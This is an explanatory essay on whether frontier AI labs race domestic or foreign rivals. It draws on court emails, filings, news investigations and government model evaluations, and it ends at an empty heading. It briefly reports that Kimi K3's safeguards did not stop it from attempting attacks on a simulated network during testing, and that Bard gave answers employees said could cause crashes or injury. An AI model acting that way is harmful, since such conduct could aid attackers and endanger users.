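# Whether frontier AI labs race domestic competitors or foreign rivals

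## What counts as racing a rival, and how to tell which rival mattered

Competition between frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, affects how quickly they release new models and how much safety work they do first. Nearly all of these labs are based in the United States or China, so each has rivals at home and abroad. American executives tend to name China when they explain why the industry cannot slow down. But in accounts of particular rushed launches, such as Google's answer to ChatGPT, the rival is often another American company. The difference matters for policy because an American law, or an agreement among American companies, could ease a race between those companies but would not bind a Chinese lab.

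A lab is racing if it moves faster, or takes more risk, than it would if no rival could overtake it. A lab that ships quickly because customers will pay for the model is not racing, even if it tests very little, and neither is one that skimps on testing out of carelessness. Researchers can use formal models of races to calculate how a lab would behave without rivals. In real cases they can't observe this, so they have to infer it from plans, dates and what the people involved said.

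### The labs

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens in China. OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) fit that description best. Google DeepMind has British roots but an American parent. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) also train large models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) divides the Chinese labs into specialists and large technology companies that can earn money from AI through their other products. The specialists include DeepSeek (a hedge fund affiliate), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai as Zhipu AI in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to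 the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The large technology companies include Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hy), Xiaomi (MiMo) and ByteDance (Doubao).

### From a trained model to a public release

Developers start a new model with pre-training, using thousands of chips for weeks or months to fit it to an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, work through problems, use tools and refuse some requests, producing a series of candidate versions. Most pre-release safety testing, which checks for dangerous abilities, misuse and misbehaviour, takes place between the late candidates and the launch. Staff run automated tests, specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, and some labs give outside testers early access. The lab adds safeguards, some trained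 into the model and others built around it, such as filters that block certain requests, and ideally tests again. Managers compare the results with the lab's safety framework, its written policy on which risks require which safeguards before training or release continues. The launch usually comes with a system card, which reports the lab's tests and the model's known risks.

If training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, labs have less time for the most informative tests, which need the final model or something close to it. Labs can test earlier versions instead, but they may then miss abilities that the last weeks of training add.

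A closed model runs on servers that the lab controls, so the lab can tighten a filter or withdraw the model after launch. The lab loses that control with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and CAISI warns that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A test can therefore stop the spread of an open-weight model only if it takes place before the weights go online.

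Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment was narrow, and its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The testers attributed their selective approach to the way Moonshot hosted the model, so the narrow testing does not prove that there was a deadline, or that a rival was the reason for one.

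### Three ways a rival can reduce safety work

The most familiar way a rival affects a lab is through its launch schedule. A lab that wants to launch before a competitor, or soon after one, sets a date, and the testers get whatever time is left. This effect is the easiest to document because people inside the company can count the days.

Competition with a rival can also draw staff and computing power away from testing. In the K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model ten attempts at the simulated network, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That was one exercise in one field of risk. A lab that moves engineers and chips from testing to a competing product may learn less from its tests, even if it doesn't shorten the testing period.

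Lastly, a company can cite a rival to argue for lower requirements. A lab may loosen its safety framework, or a company may lobby against a law, on the ground that a competitor faces no such constraint. This can happen without anyone hurrying, since the lab may run every test in full and apply a weaker standard to the results. A company can cite a competitor that is a year behind in a speech against regulation, but a competitor can determine its launch date only if that competitor might soon offer something comparable. The rival cited most often in political argument may therefore not be the one that a lab schedules its work around.

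### Four questions to ask of each case

- What had the lab planned before the rival acted? A model that appears a week after a competitor's has usually been in preparation for months. Without evidence of the earlier plan, there is nothing to measure a change against.
- What changed? The answer might be a launch date, the size of a team, the allocation of chips or the wording of a policy. An internal alarm that moved none of these is evidence of worry, and of little else.
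- Which rival did people name, and who named it? An engineer on the project, a chief executive before a Senate committee and a reporter writing up the launch know different things and have different reasons for speaking.
- Which safety work did the lab cut? A lab may bring a launch forward and still finish its tests. That is competition, but it shows no loss of safety work unless someone can point to a shorter test, a skipped one, a missing system card or a lower threshold.

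### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Internal documents and sworn testimony deserve the most weight. Emails and minutes can record what decision-makers told one another before they knew how events would turn out, usually without the public in mind. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying. But litigants choose which documents to put before a court, and witnesses often speak years later with a stake in the outcome. People also write internal messages to persuade, for instance to win a larger budget. And a founder's fear of a competitor does not prove that anyone later dropped a test.

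The next kind of evidence is a departure from an announced schedule. If a company promised a model for May and released it in March, anyone can verify that the release came early. But no one can tell from the dates why it came early or whether testing changed. Companies also announce few firm dates, so this evidence exists only for a minority of launches.

Anonymous staff accounts are often the only source on what matters most here: how long the testers had and what they left undone. Readers cannot check these accounts. A tester may know that the schedule shrank without having been present when managers decided to shorten it, and a departing employee may have a grievance. The accounts are more credible when several people give them independently, when they include details that could turn out to be false, or when the company confirms part of the story.

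Executives' public statements are the weakest evidence of motive, because executives address them to investors, legislators, recruits and customers. They show which rival a company finds it useful to name. An admission that embarrasses the speaker, such as that a competitor's launch hastened the company's own, is stronger evidence. Public statements also count for more when the question is whether a company cited a rival to argue for lower requirements. If a chief executive tells legislators that a safety rule would hand the lead to China, the statement is enough to prove it, without a leaked memo.

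Timing alone is weaker evidence than any of these. Shares in Z.ai fell by 35% in the three days around the launch of Kimi K3. Taboga reports the fall without attributing it to the launch, because the same days brought company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Inferring a race from two model launches in the same week requires at least as much caution.

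Several ordinary pressures can determine a release date even without a rival. Large customers want features by a certain quarter, and companies set the dates of developer conferences long in advance. Investors can also matter. After K3's success, Moonshot told its investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. A shortage of chips can delay a product even when the model is ready. Taboga recounts that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions for a time after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity for serving users. A rival can also act indirectly through these pressures, as when investors press for a launch because a competitor has just had one. In that case, the evidence has to show both that the competitor's launch influenced the investors and that the investors influenced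 the release date.

### How far Chinese models have trailed American ones

Whether a foreign rival could overtake an American lab during, for example, an extra month of testing depends on the size of the lab's lead. A lead is the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Published estimates instead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The two figures match only if the follower is progressing as fast as the leader did from that point.

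The longest series on the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, so the lag at the end of 2023 was at least nine months.

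The Chinese lag was much shorter in early 2025. DeepSeek R1, released that January, scored 139 on the index. Epoch AI gives 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and 143 for o1, then one month old. That suggests a lag of no more than about four months, although the margins of error for R1 and o1-mini overlap. American labs then pulled away again. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

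For 2026, the clearest measurements come from government tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using a statistical model borrowed from school examinations, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Two months later, CAISI used a similar method and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was then six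 months old.

Kimi K3 reopened the argument over how far China trails the US in AI. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the newsletter Interconnects cut its own estimate to perhaps three to five months. But thezvi was less impressed, noting that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

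The most recent measurement of the lag, from October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. This is a rough guide to the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. On the general index, Epoch AI had estimated that the open-weight lag averaged four months in the first part of the year. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for late 2026.

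| Date | Comparison | Measure | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | No Chinese model level with GPT-4 | General index, Epoch AI | At least 9 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 between o1-mini and o1 | General index, Epoch AI | Up to 4 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5 | Tests in five fields, CAISI | 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 | Tests in four fields, CAISI | 6 months |
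| October 2026 | Best open-weight model against closed models | Cybersecurity index, Mantell and Stewart | 6–7 months |

The gap between the US and China looks different when expressed as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that it had shrunk to about 3%, from 9% in May. It also quotes Stanford's AI Index, which had already put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two figures evidently measure different things, and neither converts into months.

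The American labs are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index, with Google's best model and another of Anthropic's tied just behind. Within three weeks, Anthropic had set a new record, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An American lab that spends an extra month on testing can therefore lose its place to a domestic rival, while a Chinese lab four to seven months behind would probably still trail it.

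These figures cover only released models, and labs compete on more than capability. A foreign lab can take customers by charging less, even if its model is less capable. DeepSeek R1 scored below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index, but Taboga lists R1's price at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1-preview.

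## The rivals named in founding documents, private emails and company filings

For years before OpenAI sold a product, its founders discussed competitors by email, most often Google. The emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its original purpose as a nonprofit. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines messages from the court file with others that OpenAI published in its defence.

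### Google and DeepMind, 2015 to 2018

The first message dates from 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

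DeepMind, the London lab led by Demis Hassabis, counts here as a domestic rival because Google already owned it and OpenAI's founders treated the two as one opponent.

The rivalry soon raised salaries at OpenAI. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed adding $100,000 to $200,000 a year to each person's pay. According to a later email from co-founder Greg Brockman, the founding team had been offered $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised that by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. The emails document the original plan, the change and the rival that prompted it, while most later cases have less complete evidence. However, this change affected salaries, not safety work.

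In February 2016, Musk told Brockman to raise pay offers further, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Three days earlier he had asked for a significant result within six to nine months, to show leading researchers that OpenAI was serious. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the reply from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, who had come from Google. He thought the team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-altering one would take longer. This exchange is the closest thing to a deadline set with a rival in mind, and nothing in it suggests that anyone gave up safety work to meet it.

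Much of the fear was about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk said DeepMind had a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They then told Musk that the ownership terms he wanted for a new OpenAI company could give him the same power.

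OpenAI also compared its computing power with Google's. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, had around 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. The following January, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after the other founders refused. In March 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing, so competition with Google had helped to make it dependent on investors.

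### What the 2026 trial added

At the trial in Oakland, California, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of a quarrel he had with Google co-founder Larry Page. In his account, quoted in Aaj English TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence submitted before the trial showed that Musk and Altman meant to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page and Sergey Brin at Google and Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook.

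Musk's story has some outside support. Readers of the LessWrong compilation point to a *New York Times* account in which party guests gathered to listen to the argument, though Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before OpenAI. The 2015 emails don't mention it, and Altman made the remark about Google in the first one. One sceptical reader suspects that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves and, without this quarrel, would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead. Another argues that they intensified the race by founding OpenAI, since DeepMind had previously had no real competition. Both views are compatible with a sincere fear of Google.

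The verdict settles none of this, because the jury took two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Musk had a stake in the outcome through his own company, xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) summarises the defence's argument that he sued only when OpenAI was becoming a formidable competitor to xAI.

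### China in the early record

One private exchange concerns a foreign rival. On 21 July 2017, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit AI and hardware company in 2018, and become a "government project" at an unknown date.

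The word "another" matters because the cost of computing had already led the founders to consider a change. Eight days earlier, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman had reported that all of them had doubts about staying a nonprofit. China strengthened the case. However, OpenAI's published copy has several redacted lines after Brockman's list, so the founders may have said more about China than it shows.

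Altman reportedly made a much stronger claim about the Chinese threat to the US government. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a *New Yorker* investigation, which reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that he made the claim repeatedly and, when officials asked for his source, answered that he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim called it a "sales pitch".

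Both articles rely on the *New Yorker*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kanchwala writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, while Futurism reports that one unnamed official concluded Altman had invented it, which is a more serious charge. The emails lend the story some circumstantial support. Brockman was planning for a government project that same summer, and two years earlier Altman had compared his own venture to the Manhattan Project. China did have a public plan to lead in AI, but it was a national industrial plan, not a secret crash programme to build AGI. It is plausible that Altman made the pitch, but no public evidence supports the claim about China.

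The *New Yorker* also reported on a "countries plan" at OpenAI, which PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* describes as a scheme to play world leaders off against one another. According to the *New Yorker*, executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of resigning. PC Gamer also quotes a reply that presents the work as a study of how to encourage cooperation between nations. In the *New Yorker*'s account, OpenAI would have helped create the rivalry between states that companies now cite as a reason to move fast.

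### What the litigants chose to publish

Musk and OpenAI were arguing in the lawsuit about money and corporate structure, so neither was trying to document whom OpenAI raced. Emails about Google helped both sides. Musk wanted to show why he had funded a nonprofit, and OpenAI wanted to show that he knew it would need billions to compete and had wanted a for-profit himself. Altman's first message and Musk's complaint about mental stress come from the court file. The exchange about China might never have come out if OpenAI had not published it as evidence that Musk favoured a new structure.

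Google therefore probably takes up more of the public record than it did of the founders' attention, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Messages about safety testing would have been less useful to either side in the lawsuit, so their absence proves little. Each side has also accused the other of distortion. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI complains that Musk cherry-picked Brockman's private journal, which his side had obtained through the lawsuit. A LessWrong reader noticed that a sentence in an email from Sutskever is worded differently in the court exhibit and in OpenAI's copy. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to check wording against the exhibits.

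Selection cannot explain all of the evidence. Altman gave his reason for wanting a new lab nine years before the lawsuit, when OpenAI did not yet exist, to a man he was trying to recruit. He was promoting an idea and evidently expected that mentioning Google would help.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

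OpenAI would have to decide for itself that the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. The clause provides no outside arbiter and doesn't specify how to estimate the odds. OpenAI's managers would also be conceding defeat when winning was worth most. According to the next passage of the charter, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, which gives them a reason to stay ahead.

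OpenAI took the promise seriously at the time. In a draft announcement of its profit-making arm, which Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, the company said it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. But no one has reported OpenAI applying the clause to any lab, American or foreign. The charter survived the company's 2025 restructuring. In April 2026, OpenAI issued new principles without the promise, and Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that the company would no longer step aside. The omission doesn't formally cancel the promise, but it suggests that nobody at OpenAI takes it into account when planning.

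### xAI and the argument for one more lab

OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and calls it Musk's "OpenAI competitor". At its public launch that July, xAI said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, which does little to explain why another lab was needed. Musk's testimony makes the reason harder to identify. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, but avoided having to explain this because SpaceX had bought xAI and was in the quiet period before a planned share sale.

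Musk's rival was American under either account of his motives. A charitable reading is that in 2023 he built an alternative to a leader he didn't trust, as he had in 2015. OpenAI's lawyers saw a businessman attacking a competitor.

### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic wasn't a party to Musk's lawsuit, and the suit produced no comparable set of emails about the split, so the founders' public statements are the main account of the company's purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the founding without blaming OpenAI or naming any competitor. He had concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it, and that a company that built it carefully could lower the risk from everyone's models because others would copy its methods.

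Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which works through competition for staff, customers and good press. He says it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

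That mechanism depends on labs competing for the same people and customers, so it should work best for improving domestic rivals such as OpenAI and Google. It presumably has much less effect on labs in Beijing or Hangzhou, where few researchers are weighing an offer from Anthropic. In the same essay, Amodei treats competition with foreign states such as China as a reason to keep developing AI. He rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

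Amodei concedes the main difficulty, which is that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A sceptic can add that a lab that must lead in order to do good has a moral reason for every launch that keeps it ahead, and may find it hard to tell that reason from a commercial one. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Readers can check that claim against individual launches, but they can't check his general account of the company's motives, which he published in the month of its stock market debut.

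### Anthropic's securities filing

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors and can be held liable for misleading them, so their filings are more reliable than speeches as statements of fact. But filings are poor evidence of what managers fear most, because lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable threat. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, among the usual warnings, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

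The competitive risk that stands out in Anthropic's S-1 is falling behind in research speed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by the blogger thezvi, identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A month later, Amodei's essay called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the extreme form of the same process. The two positions are consistent if the limits bind everyone, and together they suggest that Anthropic considers the race dangerous but expects to lose if it alone drops out.

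Mowshowitz's summary does not give the rivals' names or nationalities. Because the leading American labs were so close in late 2026, OpenAI and Google could have overtaken Anthropic soonest, but that is an inference from the measurements.

Anthropic's ownership structure gives its founders unusual freedom to resist shareholders who want faster launches. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would act as a safety body and notes that founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders, who argued that a careful lab should be at the front, therefore largely decide whether Anthropic races.

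The table lists the main documents and statements. China appears in one private exchange between founders, in a reported pitch for government money, and in a public essay as one of the "authoritarian states".

| Date | Author and document | Audience | Rival named | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman, email | Musk | Google | Court file |
| December 2015 | Altman, email | Musk | DeepMind | Court file |
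| February 2016 | Musk, email | Brockman and Altman | DeepMind | Court file |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman, emails | Each other and Sutskever | China | OpenAI's selection |
| 2017 onwards | Altman, reported remarks | US intelligence officials | China | *New Yorker* investigation |
| January 2018 | Musk, email | Brockman, Sutskever and Altman | Google | Court file |
| April 2018 | OpenAI, charter | Public | None; any safety-conscious project | OpenAI |
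| December 2018 | Musk, email | Sutskever and Brockman | DeepMind and Google | OpenAI's selection |
| April 2026 | Musk, testimony | Jury | Google | Open court |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, Form S-1 | Investors | Rivals in general, in Mowshowitz's summary | Securities filing |
| November 2026 | Amodei, essay | Public | Other AI companies; authoritarian states | Amodei's website |

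## ChatGPT and Google's Bard, 2022 to 2023

Until 2022, OpenAI's fear of competitors had mainly affected its salaries, fundraising and corporate structure. That November, it also helped determine when the company launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success then led Google to rush out its chatbot, Bard, despite objections from some employees who had reviewed it for risks.

### Chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

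Google could have launched a chatbot years earlier. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built one called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, which Google described in a 2020 paper. They asked to open it to outside researchers, build it into Google's voice assistant and demonstrate it to the public. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once because the program didn't meet company standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The pair left in late 2021 to start their own company. Google was cautious partly for commercial reasons, since executives also feared for its reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its parent company's revenue.

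Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022, when it employed roughly 50 people. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to the spring. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a *TIME* profile, that the company finished it in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT. Chief executive Dario Amodei decided not to release Claude and kept it for internal safety testing.

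### OpenAI's 13 days

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, an executive told staff to launch a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks. ChatGPT came out 13 days later, on 30 November. This account comes from a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). Sources with inside knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that the plan changed because some executives worried that rivals would upstage the company by launching chatbots before GPT-4, and thought that feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

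Roose doesn't name the rivals. *The Atlantic* reported a year later that rumours had circulated at OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Some outsiders suspect that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but that is a guess.

*Forbes* gave a different account, which Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog. In this version, OpenAI's leaders had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on products for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and while tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI, were causing a surge of interest in AI.

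Altman was certainly thinking about Stability, a British company and therefore a foreign rival. On 1 October 2022, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email, which Willison also quotes, became public through Musk's lawsuit. Because it was a private message to directors, written two months before ChatGPT's release, it is better evidence of motive than any of the anonymous recollections. But it concerns a different product, so it shows how Altman thought about competitors that autumn but does not explain the November decision.

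Several insiders described both the earlier plan and the reason for changing it, so the evidence that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's launch date because of a rival is fairly good. The evidence that the rival was Anthropic is weaker.

It is harder to show that OpenAI gave up any safety work, and Roose doesn't report that it skipped a test. OpenAI noted in its launch post that the model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so staff had months to study it before the launch. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. But the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety functions, didn't realise it had happened, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) reproduces. That suggests OpenAI consulted its safety staff less widely than it might have.

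### Google's code red

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, changed the company's whole agenda in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). He wanted AI products ready immediately because ChatGPT looked like a threat to Google's business model. Google's management declared a "code red" in December. OpenAI used the same label three years later, when Google's Gemini caught up, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). Google's managers reassigned several departments to work on AI prototypes and products, aiming for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*.

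Pichai relied on Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of the company's products. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended the council's meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording of her remarks, she paraphrased Walker as telling the executives that AI was "the company priority" and that they should state their concerns and get in line. Walker told them to fast-track AI projects, she said, though some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* investigation from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today, cites the recording. The recording is second-hand evidence of what Walker said, but Gennai was speaking to colleagues soon after the meeting and had no obvious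 reason to exaggerate.

Google also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing potential harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the proposal that January, based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Meta staff were circulating memos urging the company to speed up its own approvals.

### Microsoft and the announcement of Bard

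Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was working towards a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a preview of OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, concluded that the technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it. Ethicists and other employees had already warned in internal documents that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. This can't have been a response to ChatGPT, which had not yet been released. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in mid-March 2023 but said, according to Communications Today, that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

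Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, made the case for speed most bluntly in a March email. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that its head start may be only weeks. Microsoft had already launched the Bing chatbot by then, so the email is evidence of the mood at the company but not of how it chose the launch date.

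Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Google showed the chatbot again on 8 February, at an event in Paris that it had originally planned for regional search features. According to Fox Business, Google explained that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. This explanation comes close to admitting that the market had changed Google's standard for a release. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of Bing conversations because users were reporting disturbing ones.

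### The objections inside Google

Bloomberg published the most detailed investigation of Bard in April 2023, drawing on 18 current and former Google workers and internal documents. Insurance Journal carries the full text under the title *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Google had asked employees to try Bard before the public launch. In screenshots of the internal discussion, one called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One reported that Bard's suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in a note that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

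In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a formal risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. In an earlier report on the same episode, the *New York Times* wrote that two reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai had removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an "experiment".

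Employees told Bloomberg that the "experiment" label was deliberate, because Google's leaders had decided in December that it might lead the public to forgive a product's faults. At a meeting of her group that month, Gennai discussed the scores Google uses to measure how ready its products are for release. Products would still need 100% in some categories, such as child safety. But on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said that 80% or 85% might be enough, instead of 99%.

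Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Gennai said the decision on Bard was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the *New York Times* that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment.

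Gennai disputed the claim that she had played down the risks, but confirmed that she had changed the document and that the reviewers' view on launching wasn't supposed to count. Google and its critics therefore agree on the main fact. The two newspapers may have relied on some of the same people, so the company's partial confirmation is stronger evidence than the fact that both carried the story.

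### What Google cut

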